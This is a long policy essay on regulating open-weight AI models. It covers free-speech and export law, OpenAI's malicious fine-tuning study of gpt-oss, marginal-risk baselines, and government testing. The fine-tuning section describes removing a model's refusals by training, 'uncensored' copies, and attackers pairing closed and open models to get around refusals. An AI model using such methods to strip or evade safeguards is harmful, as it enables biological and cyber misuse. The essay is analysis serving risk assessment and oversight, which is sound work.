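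In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that weights differ from source code. Programmers read source code to learn each other's ideas, he argues, but even an expert can't read billions of numbers that mainly instruct a machine. He allows exceptions, such as publishing weights to protest regulation. A contrary essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to be treated as pure speech, which would subject restrictions to the strictest form of review. Rozenshtein's view seems stronger because most people download weights to run them, although some researchers study the numbers themselves.

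Courts taking a middle position would probably ask whether a restriction serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression and goes no further than necessary. A limit based on tested dangerous capability would meet that standard more easily than a ban on all large open models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. The Supreme Court has required such protections in film censorship since 1965, including a prompt decision, a burden of proof on the censor and quick review by a court. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, is more pessimistic and concludes that the Court's rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

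Export law is strongest against weights that are still private. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* likewise concludes that giving a foreigner the weights is probably a release of technology. Remote access fits less well. A bill the House passed in January 2026 would bring it under export controls, giving officials more power over hosted models but not downloaded ones.

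Publishing a model's weights puts them largely beyond the reach of export controls. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the relevant federal regulation, these controls don't cover unclassified software or technology that is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough, though a restrictive licence could complicate this. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) made the same point about the abandoned January 2025 rule on weights.

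The regulation has exceptions for some encryption software and for files ready to produce a gun on a 3D printer or similar machine. Commerce could presumably add a similar exception for the weights of models above a stated capability level, though a developer would probably challenge it under the First Amendment. The exception would also have to take effect before the developer uploaded the weights.

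Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work once a model is public, but only at the right chokepoints. According to Lawfare, the administration was reportedly considering two measures against Chinese models: trade restrictions on Moonshot AI and legal liability for American companies that host such models. These measures could make a model less convenient to use, but they would not remove existing copies.

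### One model under three proposals

Suppose a company tests a new model for biological risk. It gives different tools to four groups of 100 novices and asks each person to plan the production of a known pathogen. Experts then count the plans that would probably work. (The numbers are invented.)

| What the novices used | Workable plans |
|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 10 |
| The best open-weight model already published | 27 |
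| The new model, with its safeguards removed | 30 |
| The new model, through a monitored service | 12 |

Under OpenAI's definition, the company compares 30 with 10. The model triples the novices' success, so it is almost certainly High. The company could probably sell access, since the monitored service adds only two workable plans, but it couldn't publish the weights without a safeguard that still works after people download them.

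NTIA's approach compares 30 workable plans with 27. Three more would be unlikely to justify a restriction, so the government would let the company publish. On this view, officials should have acted when a closed model first reached that level, before the earlier open model came out.

Tse and colleagues would start from the 30, because that is what an attacker could get, and then consider the defences. They would count gaps in DNA screening against release and the existing model in favour of it, since they accept that a model adds little risk if it only repeats cheap and accessible capabilities. If the result is below their red line for biology, the likely outcome is a yellow rating and a staged release.

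If the earlier open model didn't exist, NTIA's comparison would be 30 against perhaps 10, and officials would have to consider a restriction, but OpenAI's rating would stay the same. If instead every DNA supplier began screening its orders, Tse and colleagues might allow full release, but the model would still be High under OpenAI's definition. The Manhattan Institute's independent evaluators would face the same choice of baseline, and their choice would determine whether the scheduled release went ahead.

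## Fine-tuning a model for harm to find its worst case

Once a developer has set a capability ceiling, it has to find out whether its model exceeds that ceiling. If it tests the version it plans to release, a well-trained model will refuse most dangerous requests and get a low score. That score is poor evidence of what an attacker could do after removing the refusals.

Malicious fine-tuning gives a better estimate of a model's worst case. The developer trains a private copy of its model to be as dangerous as it can, then tests that copy. OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and its study is the main public example of the method.

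### Why the released version misleads

One of OpenAI's tests consists of long questions about the five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to the release of the agent. Human experts score about 20%. The released version of gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused every question, so testing only that version would not have shown how much the model knew. A copy trained to comply scored higher than the experts.

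In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues see this as the key flaw in how developers had judged earlier open releases. Google's Gemma team and Meta's Llama 3 team, for example, had reported how often their models refused unsafe prompts.

Refusals can also look like inability. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compared four models on hacking challenges. The larger gpt-oss model solved more of the easy challenges than any of the others but none of the hard ones. It sometimes described a strategy in general terms without carrying it out, which Meta's testers thought might be a "soft refusal". Unless testers remove the refusals first, they can't easily tell whether a model is declining a task or failing at it.

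How much this matters depends on the test. The released gpt-oss never refused in OpenAI's hacking tests and rarely refused in the biology tests that ask about ordinary laboratory work.

### The attacker OpenAI assumed

A worst case only makes sense for a particular attacker, because someone with unlimited money and skill could train a dangerous model from scratch without gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker who understands machine learning, has good software for training models, can gather specialised data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. This attacker cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss but can train an existing one much further.

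The budget is generous. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the training run for the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, a million dollars buys 500,000 hours, almost a quarter of that run. An attacker with $5 million could afford the whole run, so it is mainly a lack of expertise that stops this attacker from building a similar model. OpenAI also used its own best training methods for the test, which few attackers could match.

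Most companies describe their imagined attackers much less precisely. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected the descriptions in twelve developers' safety policies. Some policies gave only a label such as "low-skilled actor", and Nvidia's did not describe attackers at all. Vague descriptions make test results hard to interpret, because a test that allows five attempts at a task simulates a very different attacker from one that allows a hundred.

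OpenAI's definition still leaves a gap. A biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss heavily for legitimate research and publish the result, and an attacker could then start from a more capable model without paying for the work. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the study's methods, notes that its review did not cover this case. The gap matters in practice because many legitimate companies have more money than the assumed attacker.

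OpenAI applied the method to biology and hacking. It left out AI self-improvement, the other danger its framework tracks, because gpt-oss was far below the High level in that area and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

### Removing refusals and raising capability

Both training stages used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

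OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests by rewarding it for complying. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it did about as well as before on a test of general scientific reasoning. This was no surprise, since people had already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

OpenAI then tried to make the model better at the dangerous tasks, using a separate copy for each domain. It trained the biology copy on specialist questions and on searching the web, because its earlier work had found that web access raises biology scores considerably. It trained the hacking copy on puzzles from hacking competitions, with a command line and a web browser, and blocked websites that contained the solutions. OpenAI published only an outline of the training and kept the harmful copies private.

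### Biology results

OpenAI compared the biology copy with human experts and with its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below High. It also compared the copy with three open-weight models from China, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The table combines the findings of Wallace and colleagues with the expert scores in the model card.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
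|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating a biological threat | about 20% | above | below | level with all three |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down (multiple choice) | 80% for the experts' most common answers, 63% for a strong individual expert | between the two | one point above | level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54%, with a median of 42% | below both | below | slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
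| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% for a strong individual expert | below | below | clearly above all three |

The fine-tuned model answered written questions well but was poor at working out why an experiment had gone wrong. It did worse than the median expert on ProtocolQA, even though OpenAI had added training data aimed at this weakness.

The one-point lead over o3 means little. o3 scores highest on the same test in the model card, which reports results for the finished model rather than the slightly earlier version used in the study. Many of the differences in the study are about as large as the random variation, which is several points on some tests.

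SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on the risks of biotechnology, ran four more tests covering work with dangerous pathogens, molecular biology, virology troubleshooting and questions that only a few specialists can answer. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include. SecureBio also probed the model by hand and, according to OpenAI, judged it less reliable than o3, with shallower answers.

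Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the web browser. The specialist training, which took the most skill, seems to have contributed less. People far less capable than OpenAI's assumed attacker could therefore get much of the worst-case capability by connecting an "uncensored" copy to a search tool.

### Hacking results

For hacking, OpenAI used "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the contestant breaks into a program or server to find a hidden piece of text. The fine-tuned copy improved slightly on the professional-level puzzles, but the gain was small enough to be chance. When each model had twelve attempts at a puzzle, the copy scored 3 percentage points lower than o3.

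OpenAI also built five simulated computer networks in which the model had to chain several steps into a complete attack. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed any of them unaided. OpenAI expected a human security professional could complete all five.

Removing refusals and letting the model browse the web had both helped in biology, but neither helped here. There were no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned copy didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. The model mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools or abandoning a promising approach too early. gpt-oss had already had a lot of training in this kind of work before release, so a little more made hardly any difference.

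Wallace and colleagues also tried training the model on successful solutions from a stronger one, and having it propose several next steps and choose the best. None of these methods added more than four points.

A patient attacker could also just keep trying. To estimate how far that would go, the researchers fitted this formula to their results:

share of puzzles solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

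Here p is the chance of success on a single attempt. If attempts were independent, α would be 1. In practice a model tends to fail repeatedly in the same way, so a lower α makes each further attempt count for less. On this estimate, the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts in private when searching a copy of public software for flaws. Against a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably alert the defenders.

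### From the results to the release

OpenAI wanted to assess gpt-oss's absolute danger, meaning whether an attacker could fine-tune it to the High level in biology or hacking. It also wanted to assess the model's marginal risk, meaning whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

OpenAI answered no to both. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned copies had not reached High. On the other question, at least one open model already came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss on most biology tests. Wallace and colleagues write that these findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss, though they accept that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability.

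The first answer depends heavily on o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was no better overall than o3, so it was presumably below High too. This reasoning holds if OpenAI was right about o3, but o3 was not far below the High threshold. METR points out that o3 had beaten the expert scores on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. In July 2025, a month before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI began treating another of its closed systems, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology.

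The second answer would have been less clear a few weeks earlier. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which SecureBio found to be weaker. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking were released during the testing, and they were capable enough that gpt-oss did not stand out.

### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. They received a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and they had an hour to question the researchers. The early results they saw came from applying the method to o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. METR says that OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and that OpenAI didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

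The reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that they had marked as urgent. Several concerned laboratory troubleshooting, the skill on which the High rating seemed to depend. OpenAI:

- corrected ProtocolQA, an earlier version of which had overstated performance, and ran it again on every model;
- added training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures;
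- created TroubleshootingBench from procedures that aren't online, so that a model could not have memorised the answers;
- reported separately how often the model failed because it refused.

These changes were substantial, and without them the study would have been much weaker on the question that mattered most.

OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations. One was to let the model make several attempts at every test and pick the best, but OpenAI expected little benefit from this. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly, but OpenAI thought dropping it would leave a major gap.

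The third concerned attackers who combine models, using a strong closed model for the innocent-looking steps of a plan and gpt-oss for the steps the closed model refuses. The reviewers wanted a combined score. OpenAI replied that closed models already answer nearly all of OpenAI's harmless test questions, so a combined score would reveal little about real malicious tasks. That is a fair objection to the proposed test, but the risk from combining models remains unmeasured.

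METR's main remaining complaint is about the threshold for rating a model High. It had asked OpenAI for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI answered that it weighs all the evidence together, and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, which it did not share. Outsiders can therefore check how OpenAI measured gpt-oss but not whether the result was below a limit set in advance. As a compromise, METR suggests that developers update their thresholds regularly but show them to the public or to outside reviewers before running the tests that use them.

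METR wrote its account under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve it. METR says that its conclusions did not change, but that OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper in the passage about thresholds. OpenAI regards drafts as confidential, which is a common position, but readers would have liked to see that comparison.

### Weaknesses in the design

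Most of the tests are harmless substitutes, since nobody could responsibly test a model by making a pathogen with it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the tests measure steps likely to hold an attacker back. The tests could overstate the risk, because a model may answer questions about laboratory work without enabling a novice to do any. They could also understate it, because a model may help in some way that they don't cover.

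Trials with people reduce this uncertainty somewhat. Zhang describes one from March 2026 in which novices answered questions on biosecurity. Those who could use several leading models, including o3, were about four times as accurate as those with only internet search. Participants could also use models such as Claude Opus 4, so the trial doesn't isolate o3's effect, and it tested knowledge rather than laboratory skill. Even so, the result suggests that o3 is a less reassuring safety benchmark than OpenAI's study implies.

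OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not the Chinese ones, because it says it lacked the capacity. The comparison therefore understates what an attacker could get from those models. This strengthens OpenAI's answer on marginal risk, since gpt-oss would probably have stood out even less against fine-tuned competitors. It does not affect the answer on absolute danger.

Ease of use matters to an attacker as well as test scores, and the researchers note that they did not measure it. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip, while Kimi K2, with about a trillion weights, needs a server full of them. Publishing a small model that is no more capable than an existing large one can still add risk, because many more people can run it.

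The estimate is also not a true upper bound. Wallace and colleagues list several ways in which they may have fallen short of the model's full ability:

- their training data was limited, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software;
- they gave the model simple tools, though other research had shown that more elaborate arrangements, such as handing parts of a task to several copies of a model, can improve results;
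- they didn't try to restore the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

The model card even describes the hacking scores as probably lower bounds. "Worst case" is therefore a slightly misleading name for what OpenAI measured, which was the best result a skilled team got from a serious attempt. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

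OpenAI was also judging its own product. It chose the tests, did the training, set the threshold and made the decision. The researchers don't discuss this as a limitation, though they say their paper was not meant to settle the overall risk level, which OpenAI decides through a broader process. The best safeguard against bias is that SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested the fine-tuned model directly. Other researchers can also use the published weights to repeat the experiment, but only after the release.

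Finally, the estimate goes out of date, because an attacker in 2027 can apply that year's methods to weights published in 2025. OpenAI assumed an attacker with good reinforcement-learning software, which it treated as a sign of sophistication. In October 2026, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced public software for fine-tuning a new Meta model, including with reinforcement learning, on the day Meta published the weights. Such software helps both legitimate developers and attackers. A developer that can't withdraw its model should therefore want the fine-tuned copy to be well below its ceiling, though nobody has established how large the margin should be.

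### Tests since August 2025

Tse and colleagues call worst-case fine-tuning a necessary step before release. But according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss was the only known frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

Meta considered malicious fine-tuning but did not use it to test Code World Model, a programming model with 32 billion weights. It compared the unmodified model with three open ones, including gpt-oss-120b, and found it no more dangerous. On one set of 40 hacking challenges, Code World Model solved 10 and gpt-oss solved 11. Meta explains that it left out fine-tuning because it assumed a malicious user who is not an expert in developing language models. It also says that a fuller assessment would include malicious fine-tuning and that it plans to report such results in future.

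This assumption leaves out the copies that experts strip of refusals and share. OpenAI's biology results suggest that removing refusals accounts for a large part of the danger. Because this model is fairly weak, the omission probably didn't change the decision.

In August 2026 Meta published Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that runs on consumer hardware. The model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, reports biology scores but no test with malicious fine-tuning. Meta inferred the model's hacking risk from the fact that it was generally weaker than Muse Spark, a closed model the company had rated as moderate risk. This inference is reasonable for ordinary use, but it doesn't show what further training could add.

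The omission would matter much more for Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta announced in October that the model had met the company's thresholds for release. Meta also said it had given the model additional safety training and that the results showed strong safeguards. The announcement doesn't mention malicious fine-tuning, though it promised a full evaluation report later. Additional safety training doesn't answer OpenAI's question about the worst case, because an attacker would remove that training. Meta also advertises that the model runs on two desktop computers, so hardware costs will deter fewer people than they do with other models of this size.

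### How far open models have passed o3

OpenAI's comparison with o3 quickly became outdated. By December 2025, according to Zhang, DeepSeek had published a model that outscored OpenAI's newer GPT-5 on many reasoning tests.

In biology, the best evidence comes from three of the tests that SecureBio used on gpt-oss. Meta has reported scores on these tests for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* gives scores for several closed models from 2026.

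| Test | Kimi K3 (open) | GPT-5.4 (closed) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | Muse Spark (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working with dangerous pathogens | 59.6% | 63.0% | 64.3% | 55.7% |
| Molecular biology | 58.9% | 51.9% | 48.0% | 54.4% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 48.0% | 49.5% | 46.9% | 49.7% |

Kimi K3 is about as good at these tests as closed models that are well ahead of o3 in general ability, and it is almost certainly better at them than o3. The size of its lead is uncertain because OpenAI's study presented o3's results in a chart and used a text-only selection of 101 virology questions, which may differ from the set Meta used. Meta's ProtocolQA scores, which are around 80% for several models, also aren't comparable with the 54% that experts scored in OpenAI's study, because OpenAI had made those questions harder by requiring short answers instead of offering multiple choice.

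A similar change may be happening in hacking. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, the unmodified gpt-oss-120b scored 61.4% when Meta tested it. The first version of Muse Spark later scored 89.8%, and Meta has since published the weights of a successor. A model that does well on multiple-choice questions may still be unable to carry out an attack, so these scores show only the direction of change.

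OpenAI defines High by how much a model helps people, not by its rank among other models, so scoring above o3 does not by itself make a model High. But if the fine-tuned copy of a new model is better than o3, the developer can't use OpenAI's 2025 reasoning to conclude that it is below High. The developer would have to measure the danger directly, for example in a controlled trial with novices.

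## Comparing a model with weights already public

Once a developer has estimated the worst its model could do, it can work out the marginal risk by comparing that with what public weights already allow. The comparison involves several choices, and a developer that wants to publish can make most of them in ways that favour publication.

### How to run the comparison

The developer starts with a specific harmful task, because a public model may be able to replace the new one for some tasks but not others. For example, it may find software flaws as well as the new model does but be unable to break into a network by itself. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) counts a model as an adequate substitute only for a stated capability.

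The next step is to list the substitutes, which include the best open-weight models, copies of them with the refusals removed, and ordinary tools such as search engines. Zhang notes that a shared baseline is often hard to establish. Two companies with different lists could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

Every model then gets the same tools and the same number of tries. Meta did this fairly well for Code World Model, the programming model it compared with three open ones. In the hacking tests, each model could use two basic tools and had ten attempts of 15 minutes each at every challenge. For other settings, such as how much randomness to allow in the answers, Meta mostly followed each developer's recommendations to avoid handicapping the competitors.

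The comparison also needs a task on which the models can score differently. Meta had all four models try to break into ten practice machines, and none fully broke into any, so the test provides very little evidence about which model is more dangerous.

Finally, the developer reports the difference and its uncertainty. Code World Model scored 32.7% on SecureBio's molecular biology test. The table compares this score with the other models' scores, using ranges calculated from Meta's published error margins.

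| Substitute | Its score | Code World Model's difference | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 47.4% | 14.7 points lower | 23 lower to 6 lower |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41.8% | 9.1 points lower | 18 lower to level |
| Qwen3-Coder | 38.5% | 5.8 points lower | 15 lower to 3 higher |

(The ranges treat the errors as independent. Comparing the models question by question would probably narrow them.)

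The first row matters most because an attacker would choose the strongest substitute, and Code World Model is clearly weaker than that one. If Qwen3-Coder had been the only substitute, Meta could not have ruled out a small increase. A cautious developer should therefore judge its model by the worst end of the range, because otherwise a small, noisy test would make almost any model look harmless.

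All three substitutes dated from 2025, and stronger open models were available by the time of Meta's report in May 2026. Leaving out the stronger models made the comparison stricter, because a new model looks more dangerous beside weaker ones.

### The current baseline for hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. In July 2026 it published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The best open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

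UK AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, of which 18 needed only a general technical background and eight would normally need more than ten years' experience. Models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The second was a simulated attack on a company network. The main simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts at it, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

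| Open model | Closed equivalent on short tasks | Closed equivalent on the network attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

The headline range of four to seven months therefore applies to GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind on the network attack, since it did worse than a model that was not the best of its time.

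UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't always tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. The networks have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they are easier to attack than a well-protected company's network. However, the institute made little effort to maximize the open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also warns that the result can't be used to predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that brought some of the largest jumps it had seen.

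The open models were much cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a full run at the network attack cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. UK AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its real costs may have differed. Two models compared at equal effort, meaning the same number of attempts, may look equally dangerous even though an attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 attempts at these short tasks with DeepSeek V4-Pro for each attempt with Claude Opus 4.5.

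The baseline rose again within weeks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. On a test of writing attacks for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

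Other estimates of the gap vary with the test. In October 2026, *Open-weight models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months on Epoch AI's own index of hacking ability, where GLM-5.3 was the best open model. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. One plausible reason is that developers can train for tests they can see. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reported in May that CAISI found the gap widening when it assessed DeepSeek V4. The claim that open models are catching up is therefore less secure than it would appear from UK AISI's figures alone.

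A developer calculates its model's marginal risk by comparing it with other open models, so it doesn't need to know how many months open models trail closed ones. That gap mainly indicates how soon a dangerous ability in today's closed models is likely to become part of the open-model baseline. For a model released in late 2026, the baseline is already high. Fixes to Firefox can appear in public before users receive them, and Epoch AI reported in October that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

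### The current baseline for biology

The figures for biology are more limited. The most useful come from three SecureBio tests that Meta ran on gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, and later on Kimi K3.

| Test | Human experts | gpt-oss-120b | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working with dangerous pathogens | 31.0% | 48.1% | 59.6% |
| Molecular biology | 33.0% | 47.4% | 58.9% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 22.0% | 40.7% | 48.0% |

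The open baseline was above the experts' scores by 2025 and rose by 7 to 12 points over the following year. The size of the rise is approximate because Meta's error margins for gpt-oss were 6 to 9 points, and Meta may have changed its settings between the two sets of tests.

GPT-5.4 and the other closed models compared with Kimi K3 earlier had little or no lead on these tests, and the same is true of GPT-5.5. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and it scored 64.7% on the pathogen test and 56.2% on molecular biology. Three months later, Kimi K3 scored about five points lower on the pathogen test and slightly higher on molecular biology, though different testers produced the scores. GPT-5.5 also beat every expert who took the full virology test, which includes images.

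On Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench leaderboard*, Kimi K3 scored 72.6% and the best closed model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 81.1%. Like the SecureBio tests, the benchmark doesn't show whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

Open and closed models differ more in their safeguards than in their capability. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the most cautious model refused almost all the dangerous questions, but the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. A novice may therefore get answers from an open-weight model without first removing its refusals. SecureBio estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead in capability, though it doesn't say that this figure is specific to biology.

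### Why downloadable doesn't mean usable

Comparing a new model with the best public one assumes that an attacker can run the public one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends running it on 64 or more accelerators (specialised AI chips) connected by fast links. Few people have access to such hardware, so Kimi K3 might hardly count as a substitute.

But 64 chips is a recommendation for serving many users efficiently, and the minimum is much lower. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, gives a command that runs Kimi K3 on eight of the newest Nvidia or AMD chips. AMD tested such a setup. The weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, or 195 gigabytes per chip across eight chips. Older chips with 141 gigabytes each can't hold that much, but *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's account, describes getting the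 model running on 16 of them after a memory fault stopped the first software package from working.

A company or a criminal group could rent eight chips for $40 an hour, assuming each chip costs $5 an hour. A lone novice would struggle more with the setup than with the cost, and could instead pay a company that hosts the model. Moonshot AI itself charges $15 per million output tokens, but hosted access lacks the privacy of running one's own copy.

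Commey says effective access begins when an actor has both the weights and everything else needed to use them. A good comparison would therefore have a separate baseline for each kind of attacker. Suppose a new model that runs on a home computer scores 45% on a biology test, while Kimi K3 scores 60% and the best existing model for home computers scores 35% (these numbers are invented). The release adds nothing for an attacker with a rented server, who can already run Kimi K3, but it adds 10 points for an attacker with only a home computer.

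The hardware barrier also weakens quickly. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer chips matched the best models from a year or less before. If that trend continues, Kimi K3's size may delay people with little money from running a model this capable by about a year.

### How the baseline drifts upward

The main flaw in marginal-risk comparisons, which Bengio and colleagues warned about, is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose developers agree that no new open model may beat the best public one by more than 3 points on a test of dangerous biology, and the best public score is 40. The next five releases could score 43, 46, 49, 52 and 55, raising the best public score by 15 points without any of them breaking the rule.

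A rise of roughly this size is realistic, since two of the three biology scores in the table went up by more than 11 points in about a year.

Measurement error makes the drift worse. With margins like Meta's, a model that was really 8 points better than its predecessor could score no higher. The highest score among many models is also likely to be partly luck, so the baseline will tend to be slightly too high.

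Small average gains can also hide an important change, because an attacker who wants to take over a network gains much more from an occasional complete success than from a better average. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps in the simulated network, six more than GLM-5.2, and completed the attack once. UK AISI and CAISI had previously seen four closed models complete it.

### Replies, and a fixed limit as well

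Supporters of marginal comparison can reply that drift reflects a real change in what is public. When the best public model scores 52, withholding one that scores 55 prevents at most 3 points of extra danger, and no decision now can remove the 12 points that earlier releases added. That is true of each release taken separately, but the same rule allowed those earlier releases, so the reply doesn't show that the rule is a good one.

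Defences may improve too. If software companies use the months before an ability becomes public to fix their products, a model that scores 55 next year could do less harm than one that scores 40 today. This is a reasonable hope for hacking, where UK AISI regards the gap as time for defenders to prepare. A developer that relies on this should still have evidence that defenders have used the time.

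The simplest remedy is to keep a fixed absolute limit alongside the marginal test and require a model to pass both. With a fixed limit of 50 in the example, the first three releases pass and the fourth fails. Below the limit, the marginal test can still catch a single large jump, such as a model that scores 49 when the best public one scores 40.

The two tests conflict once somebody else has published a model above the limit. Suppose a developer that ignores the limit releases a model that scores 55, and a more careful company has one that scores 53. Withholding the second model protects few people if the first is just as easy to run. The careful company could make an exception when its model is no more capable than the public one, even at the worst end of the error range, and needs at least as much hardware to run. This exception would never let the company be the first to pass the limit.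 It would give companies a reason to exaggerate what foreign models can do, so an outside tester should confirm the comparison.

Developers could also slow the drift by freezing the baseline for a period, as OpenAI's biological threshold does by comparing models with the tools of 2021. If every developer had to compare against the models public on January 1, the five releases in the example could together add only 3 points that year. The total would still grow each January, so freezing the baseline only delays the increase and doesn't replace a fixed limit. At the very least, a company should leave its own earlier releases out of the baseline so that it can't raise the permitted level on its own.

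## Government testing by CAISI

An American developer can ask CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to confirm its comparison independently. CAISI has tested dozens of models, and since 2025 it has published results for the leading Chinese open-weight models. The updates on its website list no pre-release test of an American open-weight model, though CAISI has compared Chinese models with one, OpenAI's gpt-oss.

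### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, he complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", but said the centre would still ensure that commercial models were secure.

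The name changed again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This probably follows Executive Order 14434 of September 29, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". NASA has added a note to its explainer by Friesen (2024), *What is Super Intelligence?*, saying that it is updating its communications because of the order. Evaluations published up to September use the name CAISI.

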